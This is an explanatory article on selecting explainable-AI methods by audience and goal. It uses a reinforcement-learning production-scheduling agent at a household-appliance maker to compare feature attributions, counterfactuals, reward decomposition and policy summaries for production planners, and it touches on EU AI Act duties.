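# Choosing explainable-AI methods by goal and audience: feature-based and model-agnostic explanations for domain experts

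## Explanation methods, reinforcement learning and a factory example

Explainable AI (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for giving people understandable reasons for what an AI system does. These methods are needed because many capable AI systems are neural networks, and even the engineers who train a large neural network cannot read its workings directly. A doctor looking at a risk score, or a planner looking at a computed production schedule, sees the output but not the reason for it. An explanation method supplies a reason, or at least information that helps a person work one out.

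The usefulness of an explanation depends on who is asking. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". Developers want to find and fix bugs, while users want to know how far to rely on the system. Many of those users are domain experts, who know the field in which the system works (such as planning, medicine or engineering) but not necessarily machine learning. Engineers often give them explanations in terms of the system's inputs, computed with tools that work on any kind of model.

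According to the specification, "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" often mean the same thing, but not always. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explainability from XAI. Explainability is the degree to which a human can understand the reasons behind a system's decisions, and XAI is the set of methods that provide the explanations.

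### Why a trained neural network is hard to read

Suppose a planner scores the urgency of a product as 2 × demand − 3 × stock, a model that anyone can read. Demand and stock are the model's features, or inputs. One more unit of stock lowers the score by 3 whatever the demand, so the planner can see exactly how the score behaves from the two weights, 2 and −3.

A neural network also starts from a list of features. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a non-linear function to each sum (for instance, one that turns every negative number into zero) and passes the results to another layer, which repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs are good. After a few layers, one more unit of stock no longer has a fixed effect. It may change the output a lot when demand is high and not at all when demand is low, because the other features determine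 which sums end up above zero. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and that a human cannot follow the exact path from input to output.

Even the owner of a network, who can print out every weight, may not understand how it reaches its decisions. People call a model a "black box" both when it is hard to understand and when access to it is restricted, but ISO/IEC's March 2025 draft of the specification uses separate terms. A model is a closed box if an outsider can obtain only its outputs, and an opaque box if it does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. According to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters does not usually qualify as intelligible. A company that trains its own network therefore has a model that is opaque but not closed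 to it, so it can use explanation methods that need the weights as well as methods that don't.

An explanation method is a separate calculation that takes a model, or just a record of its inputs and outputs, and returns something small enough for a person to understand, such as a rule, a similar past case or a ranking of the features. Another example is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number indicating how much it raised or lowered the output. If a product's stock has an attribution of −0.2, the current stock level lowered the output by 0.2.

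That number is not yet a reason. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) uses "explanation" for the method's output and "interpretation" for the meaning a person attaches to it. So "−0.2 for stock" is an explanation, and "there was plenty left, so the system made something else" is an interpretation. The interpretation does not follow automatically from the explanation, so somebody has to check it.

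### Kinds of explanation method

Some models are readable by design, so they need no second calculation to explain them. A small decision tree, for example, might have the rule that if the stock of product 8 will last less than two hours, the factory makes product 8, and otherwise it continues with the current product. Linear regression and short lists of if-then rules are also readable. Molnar would call only the simplest models entirely interpretable, such as a very short tree or a linear model with very few terms. In a regression with hundreds of features, a reader can still understand one coefficient at a time, but hardly the whole model.

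A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, applies to a model that has already been trained, usually without any thought of readability. A typical example is a chart of the inputs that mattered most to a trained neural network. Hummel and colleagues call readable models "ante-hoc", while many writers prefer "intrinsic".

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision. For example, the system picked product 8 at ten o'clock mainly because stock of that product would run out within half an hour. A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. For example, across the whole week, the system most often chose to make a product because its stock was low. Molnar also describes an intermediate "regional" explanation, which an analyst gets by running a global method on part of the data, such as night shifts only.

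A model-agnostic method needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Permutation feature importance, for example, shuffles one column of the data, such as the stock figures, among the rows, then runs the model again and measures how much its error grows. This works equally well on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a formula in a spreadsheet. Molnar describes the general pattern behind such methods in four steps: sampling some data, intervening on it, collecting the model's predictions for the changed data and aggregating the results.

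A model-specific method needs a certain type of model or access to its internals. For example, one method uses a neural network's weights to compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as one input changes. This cannot work on a decision tree, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

These labels describe different properties, so a single method can have several of them. Permutation importance, for example, is post-hoc, global and model-agnostic. The categories are also less distinct than their definitions suggest, as an example from Molnar shows when applied to the planner's urgency score. Stock has a weight of −3. If stock is 5 today and averages 3, its effect today is −3 × 5 = −15 and its average effect is −3 × 3 = −9, so today's score is 6 points lower than it would be with average stock. This calculation only requires reading the weights of a readable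 model, but its result, −6, is also the feature's Shapley value, which most people classify as a model-agnostic, post-hoc method.

### State, action, reward and policy

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a sequence of choices. At each step it observes a situation, acts, receives a number as feedback and moves to a new situation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the standard terms, which are easy to apply to a factory.

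The state is the list of features that describes the current situation, such as the stock and demand for every product. An action is an option open to the agent, such as "make product 5 next". The reward is the number the agent receives after the action, perhaps −3 for a laborious changeover between products. The policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives exactly one action for a state, written π(s) = a, and a stochastic policy gives a probability for every action, written π(a|s).

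The agent's goal is a high total over time, which researchers call the return. In the usual formulation later rewards count for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 10 × 0.81 = 8.1. An agent may therefore sensibly accept a poor reward now to avoid a worse one later, so its action can look odd to an observer who sees only the current step.

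When there are too many possible states to list in a table, engineers use a neural network as the policy. The network takes the state as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the weights so that actions with good returns become more likely. This method is called deep reinforcement learning, and its policies are as opaque as other neural networks.

A human wrote the reward function and can read it, but it only partly explains the agent's behaviour. It defines what training favoured, and the policy network that results can earn good rewards by relying on features that no planner would have chosen. Fischer and colleagues state that even with a carefully chosen reward and promising results, nobody can draw conclusions about the reasons behind the agent's decisions.

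An explanation of such an agent can cover its whole policy, a particular stretch of interaction with the environment, or one action in one situation. Saulières sorts over 250 papers by these three targets. The survey also includes readable-by-design approaches, with 54 works in which the agent learns an understandable policy from the start, such as rules, decision trees or equations, and 34 in which researchers train a readable policy to imitate an opaque one.

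### The scheduling agent at a maker of household appliances

Fischer and colleagues worked with an agent that plans production for a large German manufacturer of household appliances. Müller, Grumbach and Kattenstroth, who developed the agent, name the company as Miele & Cie. KG in *Reinforcement Learning for Two-Stage Permutation Flow Shop Scheduling* (2024).

The production line has two stages. In the first, a single pre-assembly station makes eight types of semi-finished product. In the second, four final assembly stations turn these into specific appliances. A buffer between the stages stores a limited number of semi-finished products. Every station handles one product at a time. Each final assembly station follows a fixed schedule, and the agent decides the order in which the pre-assembly station makes the eight types.

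If a final assembly station needs a type that is missing from the buffer, the station stands idle until the type arrives. When the pre-assembly station switches types, workers may have to set it up again, and the effort depends on which type follows which. Long runs of one type reduce setup effort but let the other types in the buffer run low. The planners put minimizing idle time strictly ahead of minimizing setup effort.

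The agent makes its choice on the basis of five groups of features.

| Feature group | What it measures | Numbers in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour demand | Units of each type that final assembly needs in the next 24 hours, after subtracting what the buffer can cover | 8 |
| Demand to the end of the period | The same for the rest of the planning period | 8 |
| Buffer duration | How long the buffered units of each type would last if pre-assembly made no more of that type | 8 |
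| Buffer fill | All products in the buffer as a share of its capacity | 1 |
| Last product made | A 1 for the type that the station made last and a 0 for each of the others | 8 |

That makes 33 numbers, nearly all of which a production planner would recognise at once. There are eight actions, one for each product type, and each action orders a lot of 50 units. (The numbering starts at zero, so action 4 means product 5.) Because the lot size is fixed, the agent sometimes has to order more than the line needs. *Smaller Batches, Bigger Gains?* (Müller, Grumbach and Sabatelli, 2024) gives an example in which the line still needs 51 units of one type. The agent must order two lots, and the 49 units not yet needed take up room in the buffer and time at the station.

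The planning period is one working week, which in the study means 300 decisions at this lot size. A mask rules out types that the line no longer needs for the rest of the week, but an average step still leaves three to five types to choose from. Even with three options per step, there are about 10^143 possible sequences. The study uses a learning agent because that is too many to try.

The reward deserves a closer look, because it defines what the agent ought to care about. The obvious design would penalise idle time directly. The trouble is that a bad decision causes idle time only hours later, when the missing type finally holds up a station, and by then the agent has made many other decisions that could equally be to blame. So the developers penalise an early warning sign, which they call criticality:

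criticality = 24-hour demand ÷ buffer duration

A demand of 0.2 against a buffer duration of 0.4 gives a criticality of 0.5. If the duration falls to 0.1 with the same demand, criticality rises to 2. The agent pays a further penalty whenever the buffered units of a needed type will last less than 30 minutes, and it pays for setups as well. The whole reward for one step is then

reward = − criticality − penalty for a thin margin − α × setup effort

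where α is a weight that the developers choose. Unlike the planners' strict ranking, this formula adds everything into one number, so α decides how much criticality the agent will put up with to avoid a setup. Criticality itself, moreover, is not among the 33 features. Fischer and colleagues assume that the network learned to combine demand and duration for itself, and an attribution method can only credit those two features separately.

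The agent learned in a computer simulation of the line, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Müller and colleagues describe three successive training tasks. In the first, the agent may choose only among the three most urgent types. In the second, all the types that the line still needs become available. Setup effort affects the reward only in the third. To advance to the next task, the agent must keep idle time below 100 seconds per simulated week, averaged over the latest 100 weeks. For the version that Fischer and colleagues studied, the developers also varied the simulation randomly among six weeks with different demand and buffer sizes, to make the policy more robust. The explanation study then recorded the agent's state and action at each decision. It used synthetic data that imitate realistic weeks, which protected the manufacturer's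 own figures.

A planner might see in the resulting schedule that the agent has interrupted a long run of product 5 to make product 8, although the switch requires setup effort. The planner would want to know whether product 8 was about to run out or the network responded to something irrelevant. Fischer and colleagues wanted to answer such questions for experts in production scheduling, and they made three choices, which the following steps examine. They gave feature-based "why" explanations, which assign each feature a value for its influence on the action. They used SHAP and Captum, two software frameworks that they class as model-agnostic. They also combined visual and tabular explanations, using charts from DeepSHAP, the SHAP method for neural networks, and tables from Input × Gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by the output's rate of change with respect to that feature.

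## Identify who needs the explanation and what for

Other people at the factory besides the planner might ask why the agent interrupted a run of product 5. The engineers who trained it would want to know whether the network has a fault. A plant manager has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the workers who do the extra setup may wonder why their shift got harder. One chart is unlikely to serve all of them. Since the late 2010s, several groups of researchers have published guidelines for matching explanations to people, and their shared advice is to settle the audience and purpose before looking at any method.

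Companies have often chosen explanation methods before identifying who needs the explanation. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of deployed systems in which machine learning engineers were the main users of these methods. The engineers used them ad hoc to sanity-check their own models, partly because their organisations had no framework for deciding who else needed an explanation.

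### Goal first, algorithm last

Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers from machine learning, visualization and human-computer interaction. They divided the design of an explainable system into three nested layers. In the outer layer, the team decides what the explanation is for and what it has to explain. In the middle layer, the team chooses the format and how people interact with it. The team picks the algorithm only in the innermost layer.

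In the outer layer, the factory team might set the goal of helping a planner decide whether to accept an unexpected changeover. The system then has to explain why the agent chose product 8 at that moment. In the middle layer, the team might settle on a small chart that opens when the planner clicks on the changeover. It can then compare algorithms that produce the numbers for such a chart. An engineer who starts with SHAP because the library is already installed goes through the layers backwards, and may end up with an explanation that is correct but doesn't answer the planners' question.

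Testing runs in the opposite direction, from the inside out. The team first checks whether the explanation algorithm represents the model correctly, then whether people understand the interface, and finally whether the system achieves its goal. Mohseni and colleagues recommend this order because an error in an inner layer carries over to the outer ones. For example, if the attributions are wrong, a study with planners only measures how they react to wrong attributions.

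For example, eight university researchers spent a year developing an assistant to help ordinary newsreaders spot fake news. They wanted readers to rely on the assistant appropriately and understand how it reaches its verdicts. Each round of tests led the team to revisit an earlier decision. A first look at the explanations revealed mislabelled articles in the training data. Readers then reacted badly to highlighted keywords that had hardly influenced the verdict, so the team raised the threshold for showing a word. A later study of how readers understood the assistant showed that it was usually more confident about fake news than about true news, because the training data were unbalanced.

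According to the framework, a team that chooses goals in the first step without considering its users or what the algorithms can deliver will do badly in every later test. For instance, it may promise planners "the agent's full reasoning" when it can compute only a list of influential inputs.

### Where the domain expert belongs

Mohseni and colleagues assign eight goals for explainable AI to three groups of users. AI novices use AI products in daily life and know little or nothing about machine learning. They want to understand how the system works, judge how much to rely on it, notice bias and see which personal data it uses. Data experts are data scientists and domain experts who use machine learning for analysis, decisions or research. They want to inspect a model, including where it fails, and to tune it or choose between models. AI experts design the algorithms and want to see what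 a model has learned from the data and to debug it.

A production planner fits this scheme badly. The planner counts as a data expert, being a domain expert who uses machine learning for decisions, but mainly needs to decide whether to follow a particular recommendation. The scheme lists that goal, trust and reliance, under novices. One of the studies that Mohseni and colleagues cite for it even concerns a decision-support system for clinicians. However, they say that they separated the groups mainly for convenience and that the goals overlap, so a designer can borrow a goal from another group.

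Other authors sort people by what they do with the system. *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer et al., 2021) distinguishes five classes, which Hummel and colleagues list as users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In this scheme, the planner is a user and the manufacturer is the deployer. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) had already proposed a role-based model.

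According to *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vouros, 2023), developers need explanations of an algorithm's inner workings, while domain experts and operators need to understand how the system reaches a specific decision, especially when the proposed solution isn't obvious. Vouros writes that operators have to know which real-world features affect the decision, as well as what the agent is trying to achieve, what it can do and how it behaves overall, so that they can judge when to trust it, when to take control and when to give it further advice. Vouros calls for a qualitative understanding in domain terms rather than detailed calculations.

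The agent's objectives belong on that list because the planner needs them to judge the agent's decisions. Suppose the planner learns that a low stock of product 8 was the main influence on the changeover. The planner can check this against the buffer, and it may well be correct. But the choice also depends on α, the weight of setup effort in the reward. A planner who doesn't know about α can't tell whether the network misjudged the situation or the reward gives setups less weight than the planner would. The second problem should be fixed by changing the reward, because the network is not at fault.

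McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, place people like the planner in a separate class of expert users. These users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, use the system directly. Its output does not directly affect them, but they may be legally and morally responsible for the consequences. They therefore need the explanation at the time of the decision, and it should help them challenge the output as well as accept it. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, describe a similar class of operators, who have high domain knowledge and low technical knowledge, whereas developers have the reverse.

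*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, starts from the EU's AI Act and has no class for domain experts, only providers, deployers, auditors and subjects. The planner's purpose would be closest to the deployer's, which is to check a decision against expertise. But the deployer in the paper's example is a school considering whether to use software that detects cheating in exams, so it is an organisation making a purchase rather than a person on shift.

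A designer who thinks of planners as data experts will give them tools for comparing and tuning models, while one who thinks of them as operators will give them quick explanations of single decisions. Treating planners as operators is the better default while they are doing their usual work. In the weeks before launch, it makes sense to treat them as data experts, because they may help test the agent and need to see where it fails.

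The table combines the schemes and applies them to the factory. Counterfactuals, which appear in the last column, describe what would have had to be different for the model's decision to change.

| Audience | Typical goal | Question at the factory | Kinds of method advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find faults and improve the model | What in the network causes these needless changeovers? | Feature attributions, analysis of the network's internals (Dhar and colleagues) |
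| Domain expert who tests the model before launch | Inspect, compare and select models | Does the agent rely on the quantities a planner would use? | Visual inspection tools (Mohseni and colleagues); permutation importance, readable models (McDermid and colleagues) |
| Operator | Follow, correct or override a decision | Why product 8 now, and should I stop it? | Counterfactuals (Dhar and colleagues); counterfactuals, readable models (McDermid and colleagues) |
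| Auditor or regulator | Check safety and compliance | Does the system behave acceptably in all situations? | Feature attributions, counterfactuals (Dhar and colleagues); readable models, most influential training examples (McDermid and colleagues) |
| Affected person | Understand or contest a decision | Why did my shift get all the setups? | Counterfactuals (Dhar and colleagues); feature attributions, readable models (McDermid and colleagues) |

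The last column is the least reliable. Neither Dhar and colleagues nor McDermid and colleagues list feature attributions for explaining single decisions to operators, yet both groups use attributions when they discuss a specific expert. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP for a clinician responding to an alert about a patient. McDermid and colleagues examine two neural networks that predict whether a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. Their accuracy is almost equal, at 86.5% and 87.1%. An attribution method showed that the second network gave weight to the patient's age and gender, while the first gave them almost none and relied more on the quantities a clinician would consider. McDermid and colleagues describe this as decision support for an expert user. Both groups call their tables starting points, so the tables alone are not a good reason to rule out attributions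 for planners.

### From an audience to a shortlist of methods

Dozens of methods remain after we identify the planner as an operator. Three published procedures narrow the choice, differing mainly in where their information about the user comes from.

Dhar and colleagues have the designer answer three questions in order: who needs the explanation, what it should explain and how to deliver it. The first covers the person's role, knowledge and goal. For the second, the designer chooses whether to explain one decision or the model's overall behaviour, and whether to show the influence of inputs or the internal mechanism. The designer then considers how much access to the model is available and how much computing the explanation may use. For the third, the designer chooses numbers, visuals, text, interactive tools or a mixture.

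Dhar and colleagues work through an imagined hospital model that estimates the risk that a heart failure patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The user is a clinician with little time, so the explanation should cover one patient and name the factors behind that patient's score. The hospital has limited computing power. They choose SHAP, presented as a ranked bar chart. The choice is a little odd, because they warn that KernelSHAP, the version that works on any model, often runs the model hundreds of times and causes noticeable delays. It would make sense with a small model or a faster version of SHAP.

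At every step they also ask whom the choice leaves out. Designing for "the clinician" neglects the patient and treats a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor alike. Similarly, in a factory, a planner who helped specify the agent can understand a chart that would confuse a colleague covering the desk for a week.

A weakness of these questions is that a designer can answer them all without leaving the office. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the EXPLAIN Project, starts in the plant. Its procedure has three phases, in which the team studies the operators' work, builds prototypes that include explanations, and tests them with the operators, repeating the phases as needed. The project ran from May 2022 to April 2025 with 15 partners and eight industrial use cases, including power generation, pulp production and mineral processing.

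The first phase includes interviews about the process, its risks, the operators' goals and their experience with existing systems. One question is whether those systems are always correct. The team then works out which information matters at each stage of the process, since a suggestion useful at one stage may be irrelevant at another. Finally, it rewrites each need as a question an operator would ask. The resulting dashboard for power plant operators, for example, has one panel for the question "Where is the anomaly coming from?" and another that shows whether it has happened before.

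Fieldwork of this kind turned up wishes that the general schemes lack. Power plant operators wanted the AI to raise alerts but leave the action to them, and they preferred a dashboard that they could open on demand to one that was always visible. People who work with forecasts need to know how uncertain a forecast is. In a pulp mill, operators may wait several hours to see the effect of a change, much as a bad lot at the appliance factory causes idle time only later. They think in terms of cause and effect, and the EXPLAIN Project warns that feature importance often rests on correlations that don't match this. (The power plant operators nonetheless rated feature importance as the most helpful part of their dashboard.)

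Vermeire and colleagues offer the most formal procedure, which uses two kinds of documents they call cards. A method card lists the models and data an explanation method works with, what its output looks like, how to run it, and technical properties such as its stability and how much computation it needs. Experts fill in each method card once, and anyone can reuse it. A needs card describes one stakeholder's needs in one use case, and a questionnaire helps collect this information. A data scientist then compares the needs card with the method cards, selects a method and writes down the reasons, including the drawbacks.

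The cards are separate because needs and properties don't correspond one to one. Whether a method meets a planner's need for an explanation that takes half a minute to read depends on how many features it returns, whether they are the original features, and whether the result is a picture or a formula. Conversely, returning only a few features makes an explanation quicker to read and may also disclose less about the model. A person therefore has to compare needs with properties for each case, because a lookup table can't.

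### A needs card for the production planner

The card below uses the headings from Vermeire and colleagues. The facts come from the scheduling system of Fischer and colleagues. Answers marked "assumed" are plausible, but the data scientist would still have to confirm them with the planner.

| Item on the card | Answer for the planner |
|---|---|
| Business process | The agent determines the order in which the pre-assembly station makes eight product types during a week |
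| Model | A neural network with 33 input numbers and a probability for each type as output |
| Role | Reviews the sequence and can change it (assumed) |
| Background | Recognises nearly all the features; has no training in machine learning (assumed) |
| Information needed on one decision | Which features contributed most, and what would have had to differ for the run of product 5 to continue |
| Information needed overall | Which features usually drive the agent's choices, mainly before launch |
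| Language | The plant's own terms, such as "buffer duration of product 8"; a subset of the features is enough (assumed) |
| Truthfulness to the model | An approximation is acceptable if somebody has checked it, because the planner may override a decision on the strength of it |
| Realism | Hypothetical situations must be possible in the plant; for example, two types can't both be the last product made |
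| Time | Within seconds, on request, for surprising decisions only (assumed) |
| Size | About five features (assumed) |
| Confidentiality | No restriction for planners at the company; outsiders see synthetic data |
| Robustness | Nearly identical buffer levels should lead to similar explanations (assumed) |

The completed card already rules out some options. With three to five types available at an average step, one attribution for every feature and type would produce 99 to 165 numbers, and the planner has asked for about five. Any attribution method will therefore need a further step to select or group its results. The card also contains two different questions about the same decision. Attributions can answer the question about contributions, but the question about continuing with product 5 requires a counterfactual. The data scientist should find out which of the two answers the planner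 would use.

Explanations should be selective both to limit their size and to avoid repeating what users already know. Mohseni and colleagues mention a study in which expert translators preferred a system with explanations when the explanations told them something they did not readily know. A planner who can see on the screen that the buffer is nearly empty gains little from a chart that shows the same thing.

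The questionnaire is incomplete for reinforcement learning agents. It covers features, the model's logic, similar cases and ways to change a decision, which apply equally to a loan application, but it omits the agent's expected future gains and when a person should step in. Vouros describes both needs, so it is worth adding two questions to the card: "What is the agent trying to achieve with this choice?" and "When should I take over?" A feature attribution doesn't directly answer either. The first requires at least a plain description of the reward. For the second, the company has to test the agent and find the situations in which it does badly.

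### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, imposes most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, and a deployer uses it. The strictest duties apply to systems that the law classes as high-risk.

Three articles matter for the people who oversee such a system. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the design let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, including by enabling them to interpret its output correctly. Article 26, as Hummel and colleagues summarise it, obliges the deployer to assign this oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. Hummel and colleagues criticise the Act for containing little else about these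 end users, although in a hospital, for example, the clinician is responsible for the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by a high-risk system's decisions a right to an explanation. The deployer must also tell them that such a system is involved. Krutský and colleagues list eight high-risk areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the last of which is exempt from the right to explanation. They add that legal scholars dispute whether the Act requires XAI methods at all. A company might satisfy it with good documentation and training.

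The right to explanation fills part of a gap in the original proposal. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas objected that the proposal did not specifically require explanations of individual outputs, which they considered essential for effective oversight. They also pointed out that older law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, already requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

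The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts become applicable at different times, so a company has to check the current date for its type of system. It also has to check whether the system is high-risk. An agent that only sequences lots of semi-finished products does not obviously belong to any of the eight high-risk areas. That could change if the company also used the agent to monitor how efficiently individual workers carry out the setups, because this would bring it into the area of employment.

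### How much evidence supports the guidelines

Most of this advice is based on reading and argument. Mohseni and colleagues derived their framework from published papers, and the one system they built with it was for novices. McDermid and colleagues based their list of purposes on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm it. The clinician example in Dhar and colleagues is a thought experiment. Vermeire and colleagues refined their needs card on real use cases, but when they published it they had not yet tried the decisive step of matching a method to the needs and showing the result to the stakeholder.

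The literature under review has the same weakness. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) cites one review in which fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual explanations had tested them with users, and another that puts the share for explanation methods in general below 5%. A guideline that summarises such papers can describe what researchers have proposed for each audience, but has little evidence of what works. The EXPLAIN Project is the main exception, since its advice comes from field studies and repeated tests with operators. However, those operators mostly dealt with forecasts, alarms and camera images, and a planner working with a learned schedule may have other needs.

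The advice to start with the audience and the goal was in place by 2021, and later work kept it but changed how to apply it. Dhar and colleagues also consider the computing resources required and who gets left out, and they warn against inferring a person's needs from a job title. The EXPLAIN Project visited operators instead of relying on assumptions about them. Since 2024, the AI Act has also given companies legal reasons to consider overseers and affected people, whom a development team can easily forget.

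Nearly all the authors acknowledge that one person can belong to several classes. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an expert user who wants to know both whether a model complies with regulation and whether to act on a particular prediction. Similarly, a planner testing the agent in the month before launch needs an overview of its behaviour. In routine operation, the same planner needs a quick reason for one changeover, and after a final assembly station has stood idle for an hour, a reconstruction of the decisions that led to the stoppage. It is therefore better to fill in a needs card for each decision the planner has to make than a single card for the planner.

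## Choose the kind of explanation and weigh the case for feature-based ones

The planner's needs card lists two questions, what drove a changeover and what would have prevented it. Attributions answer only the first, so the team has to choose a kind of explanation before choosing a tool.

Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, reviewed 189 studies and matched the methods to six questions people ask about an agent: how it works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to do a particular thing. At the factory, the schedule on the screen already shows what the agent will do. The last two questions both require a counterfactual, so they share a row in the table below. Bekkemoen includes the agent's objectives under "why", but the table gives them their own row.

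### One changeover, five explanations

Fischer and colleagues give scaled figures for one switch from product 5 to product 8, so the buffer durations are not in hours. Just before the switch, product 5 had a buffer duration of 0.522 and no uncovered demand for the next 24 hours, which made its criticality zero. Product 8 had a demand of 0.191 and a buffer duration of 0.174, so its criticality was 0.191 ÷ 0.174 ≈ 1.10. The agent then chose product 8 several times in a row, and by the third of these decisions the product's criticality had fallen to 0.72.

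| Question | Kind of explanation | Answer for the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Why product 8? | Feature attribution | The short buffer duration of product 8 spoke for it; the setup after product 5 spoke against it |
| Why not another lot of product 5? | Contrastive | Product 5 had no uncovered demand for the next 24 hours, and product 8 did |
| What would have had to differ? | Counterfactual | With enough of product 8 in the buffer, the agent would have continued with product 5 |
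| What was the agent trying to achieve? | Reward decomposition | Lower criticality was worth more than the setup effort |
| How does the agent usually behave? | Policy summary | It stays with one type until another becomes critical |

Fischer and colleagues calculated only attributions, so the counterfactual and reward answers are illustrations that fit the recorded figures. The study summarised the attributions for each action over all the recorded decisions, so they aren't specific to this one switch. For the action "make product 5", Input × Gradient gave −0.17 to the buffer duration of product 5, +0.12 to the buffer duration of product 8 and +0.10 to product 5 having been the last product. A planner who clicks on one changeover needs the values for that moment, which the same methods can supply.

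A contrastive explanation compares the chosen action with a specific alternative. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) distinguishes methods that contrast the outcomes of two actions from methods that contrast the objectives behind them. For the planner, an outcome might be the hour when a final assembly station would run out of product 8 if pre-assembly made another lot of product 5.

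A counterfactual explanation describes a situation as similar as possible to the real one in which the model decides differently. To find one for the switch, a search can raise the buffer duration of product 8 in small steps until the network picks product 5. Each step also has to lower product 8's uncovered demand and raise the overall fill level of the buffer, because extra units of product 8 would change all three features. Changing only the duration would produce a state that can't occur in the plant.

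Reward decomposition requires a separate forecast for each part of the reward. If Q(s, a) is the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, then for the scheduling agent

Q(s, a) = Q_criticality(s, a) + Q_margin(s, a) + Q_setup(s, a)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three forecasts for product 8 are −4 for criticality, −1 for margin penalty and −3 for setup effort, a total of −8. For another lot of product 5 they are −9, −2 and 0, a total of −11. Switching is better by 3 points because it gains 5 on criticality and 1 on margin penalty but loses 3 on setup effort. A planner who thinks the penalty for this setup should have been 7 points can see that the disagreement is about α, the weight of setups in the reward. With that penalty, the total for product 8 would be −12, and the agent should have stayed with product 5.

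The scheduling agent can't supply these forecasts. Fischer and colleagues cite a review in which Milani and colleagues report that developers must split the reward before training and that the technique works only for certain Q-learning algorithms, which learn Q(s, a) directly. The scheduling agent learned with PPO, and its training is over. But the engineers can get a similar comparison from their simulator by starting one run with product 8 and another with product 5, letting the agent make all later decisions, and adding up the three parts of the reward separately. One run of each is enough if the agent always takes its most probable action, because processing times in the model are deterministic. The totals show what would happen in the simulator, which is probably what the planner cares about.

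A policy summary can be as simple as a count. In the recorded run, the agent made up to 33 lots of product 5 in a row, interrupted that product three times, and never made products 2, 3, 4 or 6, whose buffers were mostly full. Automatic methods also exist, such as HIGHLIGHTS, which picks out situations where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, warn that summaries can oversimplify a policy and don't explain individual actions, so they won't help much with a surprising changeover at ten o'clock.

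### The argument for attributions, premise by premise

Fischer and colleagues chose attributions because demand and buffer content are central to scheduling, which made it seem intuitive to build the explanations from them. Together with their remarks on the audience, this amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The features are quantities that the experts already use.
2. Experts can compare the weights with what they know about the domain.
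3. Reading the weights requires no knowledge of the model.
4. Experts want to know why the agent made this plan, and the weights tell them.

If all four are true, a feature-based explanation is the obvious choice for a domain expert.

The best-supported part of the argument is that the features are familiar, since a planner recognises nearly all the inputs. The main gap is criticality, which the planner has to infer from demand and buffer duration. For other agents, the premise can fail completely. An agent that steers by camera has pixels as its inputs, and no driver makes decisions based on the brightness of a single pixel. Bekkemoen points out that highlighted pixels mostly show which parts of an image influence an agent, not whether it responds to a car, the car's colour or its edges. Features learned by another network are no better, since they have no names. Engineers can add a step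 that turns images into named objects and distances, but if a neural network does this, that step remains a black box.

Experts can only partly check weights against what they know. A planner knows that a nearly empty buffer of product 8 should favour product 8, and will notice if the sign is wrong, but nobody at the plant knows whether the weight should be 0.12 or 0.3. Some weights can also mislead a planner. At the switch, the uncovered demand for product 5 was zero. Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so it must give this feature an attribution of zero, although a planner would probably mention the lack of demand as a reason to stop making product 5. People may also miss problems that an explanation displays. Bekkemoen cites work by Adebayo and colleagues (2022), who found that people struggled to detect a model's reliance on spurious signals even when the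 highlighting could show them. That work concerns images, and a named feature such as "patient's age" is easier to question than a patch of pixels, but it is still worth testing how well experts can check the weights.

A planner needn't know how many layers the network has, but does need to know something about the explanation method. A SHAP value, for instance, is relative to an average prediction, and Fischer and colleagues concede that Shapley values may be hard to communicate. They propose giving planners checked statements in words, so that people without AI expertise don't have to inspect dozens of plots and attribution values. Leaving the weights to an analyst is sensible, but it makes their ease of reading a weaker argument for feature-based explanations.

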